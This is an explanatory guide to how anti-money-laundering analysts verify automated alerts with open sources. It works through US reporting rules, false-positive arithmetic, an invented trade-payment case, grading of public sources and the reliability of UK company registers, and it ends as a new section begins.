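# Checking anti-money-laundering alerts against open sources: how analysts verify what automated systems report

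## What an alert is and what the analyst must decide

Money laundering means disguising criminal proceeds so that they look lawful. A drug dealer might pay cash from sales into a restaurant's account as if diners had spent it, move it through companies in other countries and then use it to buy a house. Many such schemes pass through a bank or payment firm, so governments require these firms to watch for suspicious activity and report it. The firms use software that produces an alert when it picks out a customer or a payment. A human analyst then decides whether to report the activity to the authorities, partly by checking open sources such as company registers, court records and news reports.

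In the United States, the duty to report comes from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. Banks meet it mainly through two kinds of report, according to FDIC's *Bank Secrecy Act, Anti-Money Laundering, and Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2025), a chapter of the regulator's manual for bank examiners. A bank files a currency transaction report when a customer's cash transactions in a day exceed $10,000. But filing a suspicious activity report (SAR), which many countries call a suspicious transaction report, depends on judgement. Both go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 21.5 million currency transaction reports and 4.8 million SARs for the year, up from 4.3 million SARs in fiscal 2022.

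### The path of an alert

FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2020) divides the process leading to a SAR into six stages. A firm first runs a monitoring system, which can be anything from manual review to full automation. When the system issues an alert, someone at the firm, usually a first-line analyst, decides whether it points to a real risk or is a false positive, then escalates or closes it. An escalated alert becomes a case. An investigator gathers more information about the customer and the transactions, and a reviewer or committee decides whether the activity is suspicious enough to report. If it is not, the firm records its reasons and closes the case. If it is, the firm writes a narrative, files the SAR and stores the supporting documents. Some cases return to an earlier stage, for instance when the reviewer wants more information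 from the investigator.

FinCEN estimated that firms spend an average of 20 minutes considering whether a case merits a new SAR and 25 minutes documenting a decision not to file. Neither figure covers the first look at an alert or the research that builds a case. Most outside checking happens in those two stages, but FinCEN did not have the data to estimate their cost.

A case can start with a software alert, a referral from an employee or an inquiry from law enforcement, according to *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* from the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), which writes the manual US examiners use to inspect banks. In a small bank, one employee may handle several stages of a case, while a large bank may have a separate department for each. The process is much the same elsewhere. In the United Arab Emirates, the *Procedures for the Reporting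 of Suspicious Transactions* from the central bank (CBUAE) describes alerts as indicators of potentially suspicious activity, which staff must review and then either close or report. Some firms let software close certain alerts without human review (auto-closure), in which case the rules on automated decisions apply.

### What a rule or a score leaves out

A monitoring rule might fire when a customer makes three or more cash deposits of between $7,000 and $10,000 within fifteen days. A restaurant owner triggers it by depositing $9,200, $8,900, $9,400 and $9,100 on four different days in that period, $36,600 in all. No day's total exceeds $10,000, so the bank files no currency report. Splitting cash to stay under a reporting limit is called structuring, and the rule is meant to catch it. FFIEC describes filters of this kind and warns that one set to fire only above $10,000 would miss structuring,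 because structured deposits are often slightly below the limit.

The alert lists the account, the dates, the amounts and the name of the rule, but not why the owner made the deposits. The owner may be depositing drug money in pieces. Or the restaurant may take about $4,500 a day in cash, which the owner banks every second day because the insurer limits how much cash can stay in the building. The four deposits look the same in both cases. ACAMS Today's *An Introduction to the 360 Degree AML Investigation Model* (2017), by Peter Warrack of the Bank of Montreal, attributes such an alert solely to the thresholds and logic of its scenario. Warrack advises setting the trigger aside while learning about the customer, and returning to it before deciding.

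Other systems compare a customer's transactions with the account's own history or with those of similar customers. Suppose such a model gives the restaurant 91 out of 100, mainly because it deposits far more cash than other restaurants of its size. The score means that the account differs greatly from its peers. If the model had instead been trained on past cases, the score would mean that the account resembles ones that investigators escalated. In either case, 91 does not mean a 91% chance of money laundering. A score can be read as a probability only if someone has tested it against cases whose outcome is known.

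The score also depends on what the bank compares the customer with. If the bank has grouped the restaurant with cafés that take only cards, almost any cash business would stand out. Comparing a customer only with its own history can have the opposite effect and hide unusual activity. FFIEC gives the example of a check-cashing business, which would normally withdraw currency to cash its customers' checks. If such a business has always deposited large sums of currency, a model built on history alone would not flag the deposits, even though they are unusual for the trade.

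Rules and models flag activity as unusual or similar to a known pattern, but they do not establish guilt. ACAMS Today quotes Canadian guidance on this principle: "behaviour is suspicious, not people."

### The legal test

Nor does the analyst have to establish guilt. Under eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, the federal regulation on SARs, a bank must report transactions that come to at least $5,000 if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" any one of the following:

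- The money comes from illegal activity, or the transaction is meant to disguise such money.
- The transaction is designed to evade the requirements of the Bank Secrecy Act.
- The transaction has no apparent lawful purpose, or is not the sort this customer would normally make, and the bank has looked into the facts open to it and still "knows of no reasonable explanation".

FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), which penalised Bank of America, restates the same standard.

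Under the evasion clause, a restaurant owner who splits deposits to avoid the currency report has done something reportable, even if every dollar came from diners.

Outside checking matters because of the clause about a reasonable explanation. Under that clause, a bank does not have to report unusual activity that has a reasonable explanation. But it must examine the available facts before concluding that there is none, and the regulation expressly includes the transaction's background and possible purpose among those facts. The regulation does not list where a bank should look. FFIEC mentions account records and customer files as internal research tools, and internet media searches and subscription services as external ones.

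In the restaurant's case, a local news report might show that the owner opened a second site in the month when the deposits grew. A court record might show that the owner has a conviction for tax fraud. Either finding could change the decision, and the alert contains neither. The explanation also has to fit the activity. A second site would explain more cash, but not four deposits that all fall between $8,900 and $9,400.

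An analyst may also ask the customer. Suspicious activity reports (SARs) are confidential, and some banks have worried that asking would reveal one. In a joint statement in September 2026, US regulators confirmed that banks may ask about the purpose of a transaction or the source of funds, as long as they do not reveal that a SAR exists (summarised in Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly*, 2026).

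The threshold for filing a SAR is deliberately low. FFIEC leaves the investigation of the underlying crime to law enforcement and describes the decision to file as inherently subjective. Examiners should therefore focus on whether the bank's process is sound. They should not criticise a bank that followed its procedures and decided against filing unless the failure to file is significant or there is evidence of bad faith.

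A bank generally has 30 calendar days to file a SAR after it first detects facts that may justify one, or up to 60 if it has not identified a suspect. The period begins when a review gives the bank reason to suspect the activity, not when the software generates the alert, because, as FFIEC notes, an innocent event such as an inheritance or a house sale can trigger one. The bank therefore has time to check the alert, but it must finish the review within a "reasonable period", which depends on the facts of the case. An ongoing laundering scheme calls for the bank to telephone law enforcement immediately as well as file a SAR.

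The dollar thresholds may rise. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the department was working on increases that would take into account how long a bank has known its customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

### False positives and missed cases

A false positive is an alert on innocent activity. A missed case is suspicious activity that the system never flagged or that someone wrongly dismissed. Suppose a bank has 100,000 customers, of whom 100 are laundering money, and its rule flags 60% of the launderers and 1% of everyone else. The bank gets 60 correct alerts and 999 false ones, so 94% of its alerts are false positives even though the rule doesn't flag 99% of innocent customers. The other 40 launderers don't appear in the alert statistics. If the bank tightens the rule so that it flags only 0.5%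 of innocent customers but also only 40% of launderers, the number of alerts falls by about half. The false-positive share falls only from 94% to 93%, and the number of missed launderers rises from 40 to 60.

Real figures are harder to find. People in the industry often repeat that 90 to 95% of alerts are false positives. *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*, a guest post by Keith Furst on a software vendor's site, credits that range to the accounting firm PwC, but the post only repeats the figure and isn't evidence for it. A paper on the website of Swift, the bank-messaging network, gives a wider range of about 70 to 95%, with 2 to 10% of alerts leading to a report, and acknowledges that such data are difficult to collate.

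The best-documented numbers are old and come from an industry body. In the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, 19 US banks reported that they had reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed more than 640,000 SARs. The share of alerts that led to a SAR could be higher or lower than the 4% these totals suggest. FinCEN notes that the alerts in the survey concerned only money laundering, while the SARs also covered fraud. Several alerts can also contribute to a single SAR.

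The same survey found that banks filed SARs on 42% of the alerts they had turned into cases, so more than half of the alerts that passed the first review ended without a report. Whether those alerts count as false positives depends on how the person counting defines the term. Neither a closed alert, which the analyst may have misjudged, nor a SAR proves whether a crime occurred.

Banks learn little about what happens after they file a SAR. In the survey, banks that tracked follow-up inquiries from law enforcement reported them for a median of 4% of SARs. This probably understates how much the authorities use the reports, because investigators can search them without contacting the bank. FinCEN counted more than 63.9 million searches of Bank Secrecy Act data in fiscal 2025, and 11.7% of the investigations that IRS Criminal Investigation opened that year began with a filing under the act. Still,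 a bank that hears nothing back has no reliable way to tell which of its decisions were right.

### Open sources and independent checks

Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is information lawfully gathered from public or commercially available sources and assessed for a purpose. Search results therefore become intelligence only once the analyst has worked out who published the material, whether it concerns the customer and how it bears on the alert.

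Financial intelligence units, the government units that receive banks' reports, rely heavily on open-source intelligence (OSINT). Of the 61 units that answered the survey in Egmont Group's *Use of Open Source in FIUs' Operational & Strategic Analysis* (2023), 59 used it. They most often did so after analysing the financial data, to support, corroborate, develop or verify what they had found. These are different activities, and an analyst who looks for support for a conclusion is not testing it. Bank analysts may work differently, but they face the same temptation to look for support instead of testing their conclusions.

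An independent check uses evidence the system did not use and could contradict the system's conclusion. Running the deposit rule again on the same four deposits meets neither condition. Searching for the restaurant's name and the word "laundering" brings in new evidence, but an empty result would not clear the owner, and many analysts would not treat it as if it did. A better check looks for something that should be true if the innocent explanation is correct. If the cash comes from a second restaurant, a licence, an inspection record or a dated news item should show that the second one was open when the deposits began.

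Some of the methods for judging reliability in the Egmont Group survey would fail this test. Some units treat information as reliable if it has circulated widely, although twenty websites may all have copied one report. Others rely on what the subject or the subject's associates have posted. The owner's announcement of a second restaurant adds information the software did not have, but a launderer could have posted the same announcement.

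### Three things an analyst may be validating

People speak of "validating an alert" when they mean quite different tasks, and evidence that settles one of them can leave the others open.

One of the analyst's tasks is to confirm that the alert's data are right. The analyst checks whether the four deposits took place, in these amounts and in this account, and whether the software counted a corrected entry twice or attached another customer's deposit to the owner. The bank's own records are enough to settle these questions, but the answers show only whether the rule fired correctly. Open sources seldom help with this task, except where the alert is a match between the customer's name and an outside list.

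The analyst must also decide whether the activity is suspicious, which is the legal question. To do so, the analyst needs to know about the business, its customers and the origin of its cash, and much of that information may lie outside the bank.

The analyst's newest task is to judge whether a machine-written conclusion is sound. Software, including AI agents that run the searches themselves, can now produce a finished paragraph instead of a bare alert. Suppose the paragraph attributes the deposits to a second restaurant and recommends closing the alert. The analyst must check that the cited source exists, that it concerns this owner, and that the restaurant opened before the deposits were made. If the source describes another restaurant of the same name, approving the paragraph puts a false statement on file, even if the recommendation is correct. The recommendation can also be wrong when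 every sentence in the paragraph is true, because the agent never searched the court records that held the owner's conviction.

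## Working an alert step by step

An analyst can work an alert in nine steps: find out why the system raised it, check the data the system used, write down the possible explanations, read the bank's own records, list the outside facts that would distinguish the explanations, search for those facts, weigh the results, decide, and write the record. A first-line analyst may stop after reading the bank's records and leave the outside search to an investigator. Either of them may return to an earlier step because of what they find.

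The case below, including its companies and records, is invented. Tessaly Tile is a small American firm with one owner. In 2023 it told its bank that it imported floor tiles from Spain, sold them to builders and expected to send about $45,000 abroad each month. In March 2026 the bank's monitoring system issued an alert on Tessaly's payments to Quillon Lighting, a company in Hong Kong.

### Find out why the system fired

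This alert's rule adds up a customer's payments to countries outside its stated trade and fires when the 30-day total exceeds three times what the customer expected to send abroad in a month. For Tessaly, that limit is $135,000.

A rule like this gives the analyst a clear but blunt reason for the alert, according to *The Wolfsberg Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II*, from the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks. When a machine-learning model issues the alert, many factors may have contributed. The group therefore wants banks to show analysts which features influenced the model, and suggests that a language model could summarise them. Checking the underlying payments takes longer than reading such a summary, but it lets the analyst see whether the summary has left anything out.

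An analyst who misunderstands the trigger may answer the wrong question, for example by explaining why Tessaly is buying more Spanish tiles. The investigation model in ACAMS Today makes this error easier to spot because the closing notes must explain why the activity that triggered the alert was or was not suspicious.

### Check the data behind the alert

The alert lists four payments to Quillon, totaling $252,500. The bank's payment records contain only three, of $58,000, $61,500 and $66,500. Another bank had returned the $66,500 payment because of a missing address, and the system counted it again when Tessaly's bank resent it. The correct total is $186,000, which is still above the limit, so the alert stands. If each payment had been $40,000, the double count would have raised the total from $120,000 to $160,000 and caused the alert by itself.

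The analyst can check only the payments, which is faster, or also check the customer profile that the system compared them with, which may be out of date. Tessaly's profile dates from 2023. If the owner has since told a branch about a new line of business, the system may have raised the alert only because nobody updated the profile.

Totals that don't match the account ledger are the clearest sign of bad data. If several alerts contain the same fault, the analyst should tell the people who run the system, because closing the alerts one by one doesn't fix it.

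### Write down the explanations

Before looking any further, the analyst writes down what could have produced the payments:

- **New product:** Tessaly has started to import lighting.
- **Purchasing agent:** Tessaly still buys only tiles, but now pays for them through Quillon.
- **Fraud victim:** A criminal posing as a supplier has tricked Tessaly into paying.
- **Moving money:** Tessaly is sending criminal money abroad for someone else, disguised as payment for goods.

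Writing these down first makes it harder to settle on one explanation and then collect whatever fits it. Richards Heuer describes this habit in the CIA's *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999), a chapter he wrote for intelligence analysts. He also cites research on medical diagnosis in which students who said they focused on collecting information thoroughly, instead of forming and testing hypotheses, made less accurate diagnoses than average.

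The analyst should also separate facts from assumptions and unknowns, as the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* recommends. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the protocol for people investigating war crimes and human-rights abuses, but much of its advice on searching applies equally well to a bank. In Tessaly's case, the three payments are a fact, Quillon's lighting business is so far an assumption based on its name, and whether any goods arrived is unknown.

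Listing two possible explanations for an alert takes less time than listing four, but an analyst with only two may treat evidence against one as proof of the other. If a later finding fits none of the listed explanations, the list is missing at least one.

### Start with the bank's own records

The bank's records are quick to search, and searching them cannot alert the customer. They also show what is normal for the account. Their weakness is that the customer supplied much of the information in the customer file.

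The analyst has to decide how much of this material to read. In the 360-degree model, described in ACAMS Today, the scope of an investigation is its breadth (how many connected customer relationships the analyst includes) plus its depth (how far back the analyst looks). Both should extend only as far as the risk requires. Within that scope, the analyst learns what the customer does, compares this with the activity in all the accounts, and investigates whatever does not clearly fit. The article does not test whether investigators who use the model make better decisions.

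For Tessaly, the analyst includes the owner's personal account and looks back twelve months. Wages, rent and payments from builders all look normal. Payments to the Spanish tile maker have continued at their usual level, which makes the purchasing-agent explanation unlikely. Fraud against Tessaly is also unlikely, because a call note shows that bank staff telephoned the owner before releasing the first payment to Quillon, and that the owner had met the supplier at a trade fair and confirmed the account number in person.

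The twelve-month review also shows that, in the weeks around the Quillon payments, Tessaly received $124,000 from Dunmere Auto Sales, a used-car dealer that had never paid it before. This money, which was not in the alert, covered two-thirds of what Tessaly sent to Hong Kong. An analyst who looked only at outgoing payments would have missed it. If widening the scope by one account or a few months changes the conclusion, as it does here, the original scope was too narrow.

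A first-line analyst could now escalate the alert, because nothing in the bank's records explains why a car dealer would pay a tile importer.

Analysts do not always have to start with the bank's records. The Egmont Group survey of government intelligence units found two alternatives to the usual order, in which financial data comes first. In one, open-source material prompted a suspicious transaction report, which then led to financial analysis. In the other, the units used financial data and open sources together throughout. The survey did not cover banks or test which order works best.

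A bank that already has an alert can narrow its search of open sources by starting with its own records. Starting with open sources makes more sense when a news report prompted the review. Moving back and forth between the two lets the analyst follow a lead as soon as it appears, but a news report can then influence how the analyst interprets the payments. Dated notes let a reviewer see whether the analyst looked at the report or the payments first.

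### List the outside facts that would tell the explanations apart

The two remaining explanations are that Tessaly has a new product or that it is moving money for someone else. The analyst next asks what public evidence each would leave.

| Question | If Tessaly sells lighting | If Tessaly is moving money | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did goods arrive from Quillon? | Shipments soon after the payments | No shipments, or goods worth much less than the payments | Shipping and customs data |
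| Was Dunmere in business when it paid? | Yes, with a use for lighting | Perhaps not | Company and licence registers |
| Do Tessaly and Dunmere share an owner? | Probably not | Possibly | Company registers |
| What kind of office does Tessaly have? | A small one | A small one | Maps and property records |

The analyst can drop the row about the office, because the answer would be the same either way. The analyst could instead search for everything about Tessaly, which might reveal something nobody thought to ask about but can also produce more material than anyone can assess. Information overload was the most common difficulty listed in the Egmont Group survey, ahead of data security laws and other legal obstacles.

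Published lists of warning signs can suggest questions. *Trade-Based Money Laundering* (2021), by the Egmont Group and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the global standards, lists several that are relevant to Tessaly. They include trade that does not match a firm's stated business, purchases financed by sudden transfers from third parties, a residential address for a business that would need commercial space, and a website made up of text copied from other sites. The paper also cautions that a single indicator may not justify suspicion, and that some indicators require customs or price data that private firms do not have.

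Open sources can often establish that a company exists, who its registered owners are, what it trades in, where its premises are, which companies it deals with and whether it has been in court, though some sources are more reliable than others. They can rarely establish where a particular sum of money came from. A register may show who owns Dunmere, but not who gave Dunmere the $124,000. That information is in Dunmere's bank records, which the analyst at Tessaly's bank cannot see. An analyst who claims to have traced the money using a website has almost certainly gone beyond the evidence.

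### Search

An analyst can use a general search engine or a commercial database. A search engine covers more of the web, but it was not designed to find financial crime and may rank the most relevant page low, as the Wolfsberg Group's *Negative News Screening FAQs* points out. Its results also vary between users and over time. A commercial database lets the analyst filter by type of offence or date, but covers only the sources its owner has chosen.

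Adding "investigation" or "alleged" to Tessaly's name in a search would bring up many irrelevant pages, while "money laundering" or "bribe" is more precise. For Quillon, the analyst should search in Chinese as well as English. OHCHR also suggests deciding beforehand what would count as incriminating or exonerating, so that the search terms cover both. It warns against using a false identity to access restricted social media pages or to draw information out of people.

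In the invented case, the investigator searches on 14 April 2026 and finds three things.

A commercial shipping database lists two containers of light fittings that Quillon sent to Tessaly, which arrived on 2 and 9 April. This largely explains away the original alert, since Tessaly is importing lighting and paid for it shortly before it was shipped. The database gives the weight and description of the goods but not the price, so it doesn't rule out an inflated invoice.

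The state's register of car dealers shows that Dunmere surrendered its licence in November 2025, more than three months before it first paid Tessaly. This supports the suspicion, though not in the way the alert suggested. A company that no longer sells cars could still have honest reasons to pay an importer, but it is unlikely to need a large order of showroom lights.

A business directory places Tessaly's registered office in a building shared with forty other companies. FATF and Egmont Group include mass registration addresses among their warning signs, but many honest small importers also rent a desk in such a building and keep their stock elsewhere. The address therefore doesn't show whether Tessaly is legitimate, and it would be a mistake to count it as grounds for suspicion just because it matches a listed warning sign.

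Analysts often discover that a search was poor when they repeat it with a small change, such as the company's former name or a different spelling, and find an important result that the first search missed.

### What a search for adverse media is worth

The investigator also searches for news linking Tessaly or its owner to crime and finds none. This should change the investigator's view only a little, as simple arithmetic shows.

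Suppose, purely for illustration, that 5% of alerts are truly suspicious, and that adverse news exists for 10% of the suspicious customers and 1% of the innocent ones. Suppose also that the search finds all of this news, and that every article it finds is about the right person.

Out of 10,000 alerts, 500 are suspicious and 9,500 are innocent. The search finds adverse news about 50 of the suspicious customers and 95 of the innocent ones. A hit therefore raises the probability that a customer is suspicious from 5% to about 34% (50 of 145), but about two-thirds of the customers with adverse news are still innocent.

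The other 9,855 searches come back empty, and 450 of those customers are suspicious. An empty search therefore lowers the probability that a customer is suspicious only from 5% to about 4.6%. If the bank closed every alert with an empty search, it would close the alerts on 450 of the 500 suspicious customers.

An empty search means little here because newspapers rarely write about ordinary people, whether honest or not. The Wolfsberg Group makes the same point about typical retail customers and says a bank may reasonably skip the search where it would add almost nothing. Politicians and large companies get more coverage. If news existed for 60% of suspicious customers in these groups and 5% of innocent ones, an empty search would lower the probability that a customer is suspicious from 5% to about 2.2%. A hit would raise it to about 39%, not much higher than a hit did in the earlier example.

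Real searches miss some of the news, so an empty result is even weaker evidence in practice. Local law can also limit what a search finds. The Wolfsberg Group notes that in many countries the names of people facing prosecution are not normally public, and data protection rules may allow people to have unfavourable material removed.

### Weigh the results

The analyst can weigh the findings in a grid with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, as Heuer recommends in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, another chapter for intelligence analysts. The analyst removes evidence that fits every explanation equally well, tries to disprove each explanation instead of proving a favourite, and then asks how the conclusion would change if a key piece of evidence were wrong.

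In Tessaly's case, the shared office and the empty news search provide little or no evidence for either explanation. The containers are strong evidence that Tessaly imports lighting. But they do not rule out that it is moving money, since Tessaly could import real lights and use the purchase to send Dunmere's money abroad. FATF and the Egmont Group note that criminals use legitimate trade to disguise and move their proceeds. A grid that forced the investigator to choose one explanation would therefore give the wrong answer.

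The case for suspicion now depends heavily on the licence register entry. If that entry were for a different Dunmere, the case would be much weaker, so the investigator should first confirm that it refers to the same company.

The grid has less evidence behind it than its popularity might suggest. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned fifty intelligence analysts to use the method or not. The trained analysts did not follow all its steps, and there was mixed evidence that it reduced confirmation bias, the habit of favouring whatever supports an existing view. The method may even have made judgements less consistent and less accurate. An investigator could reasonably skip the full grid and keep two of its questions: would this evidence look the same if the other explanation were true, and what if the most important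 piece is wrong?

### Stop searching or ask the customer

More searching can make an investigator more confident without improving the decision. The CIA chapter describes an experiment in which eight experienced horse-race handicappers ranked the horses in 40 past races, with the names removed. They used first 5, then 10, 20 and 40 items of information about each horse, which they had chosen as the most useful. Their average accuracy stayed the same, but their confidence kept rising. In a similar experiment, 32 psychologists read a case file in four parts and became much more confident but hardly more accurate.

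The racing experiment involved only eight people, and Heuer accepts that extra information sometimes helps. The handicappers also began with the facts they considered most important, while an investigator may still be missing an important fact. So the useful test is whether any remaining check could change the decision. The licence register was worth searching because it could change the decision, unlike a fifth business directory confirming Tessaly's address.

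Sometimes the investigator can stop much earlier. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Alert Review, Case Investigation, and STR or SAR Decision Making* (2022) tells staff to escalate immediately if the facts at the first review may already be enough for a report. It also tells investigators to recommend filing when the deadline arrives if the facts meet the legal definition, even if some activity remains unexplained.

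Asking the customer is worthwhile when only the customer is likely to know the answer. The owner can explain why Dunmere paid Tessaly, which no public source will show. The Wolfsberg Group says banks should give analysts a way to ask, either directly or through a relationship manager or call centre. Asking early can save hours of searching if the answer is simple and easy to check, but a false answer is easier to recognise after the search. In either case, the bank must not tell the customer about a report, and the Central Bank of the UAE says that waiting for a reply should not delay a recommendation to file.

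Tessaly's owner replies on 17 April that Dunmere bought lights for its showroom, and sends an invoice for $124,000 of "assorted fixtures". The explanation looks doubtful because the licence register shows that Dunmere had given up its licence months earlier, and the invoice doesn't itemise the fixtures. Without the register, the explanation might have sounded reasonable.

### Decide

The investigator can recommend closing the case, filing a report, or taking more time for a specific check. In Tessaly's case, the payments to Hong Kong that triggered the alert have a good explanation, but the law covers all the suspicious activity that the bank has found. The bank still has no reasonable explanation for the $124,000 from Dunmere. The investigator recommends a report about that money, mentions the payments to Quillon because they show where much of it may have gone, and includes the shipping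 evidence that the lighting trade is real.

The report does not have to identify a crime, but ACAMS Today advises investigators to look first for an offence that could have produced the money, such as fraud or drug trafficking, and to rely on warning signs if they cannot find one. It cautions against filing a report that cites warning signs without explaining why they make the activity suspicious. If the reasons for reporting Tessaly would apply equally to every importer with a new supplier, the investigator has not yet explained the suspicion.

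The bank decides separately whether to keep Tessaly as a customer. Under the same model, it considers ending the relationship when it files a report and the risk is more than it is willing to accept.

### Write the record

Another person should be able to repeat the check from the record alone. The entry for the licence search might look like this:

| Item | Entry in the invented case |
|---|---|
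| Question | Was Dunmere trading as a car dealer when it paid Tessaly? |
| Source and query | State register of car dealers; searched "Dunmere Auto Sales", including inactive licences |
| Date and person | 14 April 2026, 10:40; investigator's name |
| Result | Dunmere surrendered its licence in November 2025 |
| Saved copy | Image of the full page, its web address and the case file number |
| Identity | Address and owner's name match those on Dunmere's company registration |
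| Reasoning | A dealer without a licence has little need for showroom lights (added on 17 April, after the owner's reply) |
| Contrary evidence | Dunmere may have moved into another trade; Tessaly did import lighting |

The saved copy matters because website owners can change or delete a page at any time. OHCHR says that a screenshot or PDF may be enough for internal work, but that evidence for court needs at least the web address, the page's source code and an image of the full page. It also recommends recording a hash, a short code calculated from a file that will almost certainly change if anyone alters the file.

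The investigator doesn't need to save every search result. OHCHR considers that too much work for too little value. But the record should include searches that found nothing, with the exact search terms. A reviewer can't tell from "No adverse media found" whether the investigator searched for the owner's name, in which language or how far back. Writing the notes during the search also helps, because notes written afterwards tend to omit the searches that led nowhere.

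How much to write depends on the outcome. A report needs supporting documents, but under US guidance banks don't have to document a decision not to file, and a short statement is usually enough for those that do, as Doeren Mayhew's *Suspicious Activity Governance* explains. A short note saves time on routine closures, but a fuller one is worth the effort when the decision was close, because the same customer may trigger another alert in six months and the next analyst will need to know what has changed.

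A colleague can test the record by repeating one search from it. If the result differs and the record contains no saved copy, nobody can tell whether the page has changed or the investigator misread it.

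## Choosing and grading outside sources

The suspicion about Tessaly rests on the licence register's entry for Dunmere Auto Sales. That entry deserves more weight than the owner's invoice because the state was recording its own decisions to issue and withdraw the licence, while the invoice came from the person under review.

Some information on official websites lacks this advantage. The same state's company register may name Dunmere's owner, but the state took that name from a form Dunmere filled in. The analyst therefore needs to know who first supplied a fact as well as who published it.

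### What each source can prove

In the table below, a blockchain explorer is a website that shows the public record of cryptocurrency payments. A commercial risk database is a subscription service that combines registers, sanctions lists and news.

| Source | What it can prove | Who supplied the facts | How it goes stale | How people fake or misuse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company and ownership registers | The company exists; what it filed and when | Mostly the company | Owners change between filings | False names, or stand-ins for the real owner |
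| Court and insolvency records | Someone brought a case; what the judge ordered | The parties for claims, the court for orders | Appeals and settlements follow | Invented disputes that produce real orders |
| Sanctions lists | A government has sanctioned this name | The government | A list can change on any day | Moving assets to a company that no list names |
| Regulators' warnings | A regulator warned about a firm | The regulator, often after complaints | Old warnings stay online | Fraudsters trade under an honest firm's name |
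| News archives | A publisher printed a claim on a certain date | Reporters, witnesses, press offices | Papers cover the arrest but not the acquittal | Paid or invented articles |
| Company websites | How the company describes itself | The company | Abandoned sites stay online | Copied text, invented staff |
| Social media | An account posted something | The account holder | Old jobs and addresses remain | False accounts, bought followers |
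| Maps and images | How a place looked on the day of the picture | Mapping firms, satellite operators, users | Pictures may be years old | Edited pictures, false locations |
| Shipping and trade data | Someone declared goods; a ship reported a position | Importers, carriers, ships' transmitters | Entries arrive late or change | False descriptions, values and positions |
| Blockchain explorers | One address paid another at a certain time | The network for payments, people for name labels | Labels outlast a change of control | Payments between one person's own addresses |
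| Commercial risk databases | What the provider had collected by a certain date | Registers, lists, news and websites | Updates lag behind the originals | Planted stories that the provider copies |

A genuine court record can document a fake dispute. In the Russian Laundromat, a scheme that ran from about 2010 to 2014, companies pretended to default on loans that had never existed. Moldovan judges then ordered payment, which gave transfers of Russian money an official reason. A more common mistake is to quote the complaint that opens a lawsuit, which contains only one side's allegations, as if the court had agreed with it. Only a judgment shows what the court decided.

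Shipping data are better evidence that goods moved than that they didn't. US customs releases details of cargo that arrives by sea, but importers can ask it to withhold their names, and the releases don't include air cargo. If the investigator had found no containers from Quillon, Tessaly might still have received its lights by air.

Analysts need to know when a picture was taken. The mapping company took its street photograph of Dunmere's lot full of cars in 2023, so the photograph only seems to contradict the licence register. A cryptocurrency payment has an exact time, but the sending address doesn't include a name. If a blockchain explorer labels the address as an exchange or a scam, the label comes from the company that runs the site or from its users, and either can be wrong.

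Commercial databases save time because they search many sources at once. In *How to use Open-Source Intelligence (OSINT) for investigations*, Moody's counts almost 600 million companies and other entities in its own product and advises investigators to treat such data as a starting point. It also suggests that tools built on large sets of register data may be more reliable than those built on small ones, though it has a commercial interest in saying so. A larger database covers more companies, but it can still reproduce false filings, so the analyst should open the original filing before relying on it.

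Under US rules, a bank must avoid a company if sanctioned people together own half or more of it, even if the company itself is not on a sanctions list. To apply this rule, an analyst must find out who owns the company, which is often the hardest fact to establish.

### How far to trust a company register

Until recently, Companies House, the agency that runs the UK's company register, published almost anything that companies declared. *Getting Companies House in order*, written by the consumer group Which? before Parliament changed the law in 2023, quotes a notice on the register's website saying that "Companies House does not verify the accuracy of the information filed". Yet in a survey of more than 1,400 Which? members, 29% wrongly thought that the agency checked directors' identity documents.

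Companies House began mandatory identity checks on 18 November 2025. New directors must prove their identity before taking up the post. New "people with significant control", the UK's term for beneficial owners, have 14 days to do so. Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026) describes them as people who may hold more than 25% of the shares or votes, have the power to appoint or remove directors, or otherwise influence key decisions. The agency also has new powers to query and reject filings, according to Companies House's *Why identity verification is good for business* (2025).

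Companies House reported in *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) that, after one year, about 90% of live companies had complied and it had verified more than 12 million appointments. The checks led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data and revealed 14,000 inaccurate addresses for people with significant control. Salvador (2026) gave more exact compliance figures in *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*. On 11 November 2026, 88.1% of companies were compliant and another 11.4% were on a route to compliance or enforcement.

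Shareflo's *Extent of UK Director fraud could be greater than previously thought*, an analysis by a commercial firm, counted 52,397 companies that were seriously late with their annual statement on 1 September 2026 but had not been a year before. By 19 September, 13,401 of them had caught up. Of the 38,996 that had not, 33,675 had at least one director who showed no sign of having verified their identity. Shareflo suggests that these companies could have fraudulent directors. Some of those directors may instead have died, moved away or abandoned the business, so a missing identity check gives the analyst a reason to ask questions but is not evidence of fraud.

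A completed identity check proves that people are who they claim to be, as Companies House explains, but not that they own the shares. Someone paid £500 to lend their name to the real owner can pass the check with a genuine passport.

A register can also fail to show who owns a company without anyone lying. If five partners each hold 20% of a company, none of them reaches a 25% threshold, and the register may correctly name no owner. The owner may also be another company in another country. *The Role of Beneficial Ownership Transparency in the Hard Power Era*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites China's foreign exchange authority, which bought stakes in European businesses through seven companies in the British Virgin Islands that controlled 28 holding companies in Luxembourg. An analyst who started from one of the European businesses would need information from both places, and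 RUSI describes actual access in the riskiest British overseas territories as "suboptimal".

### Who can look up a company's owners

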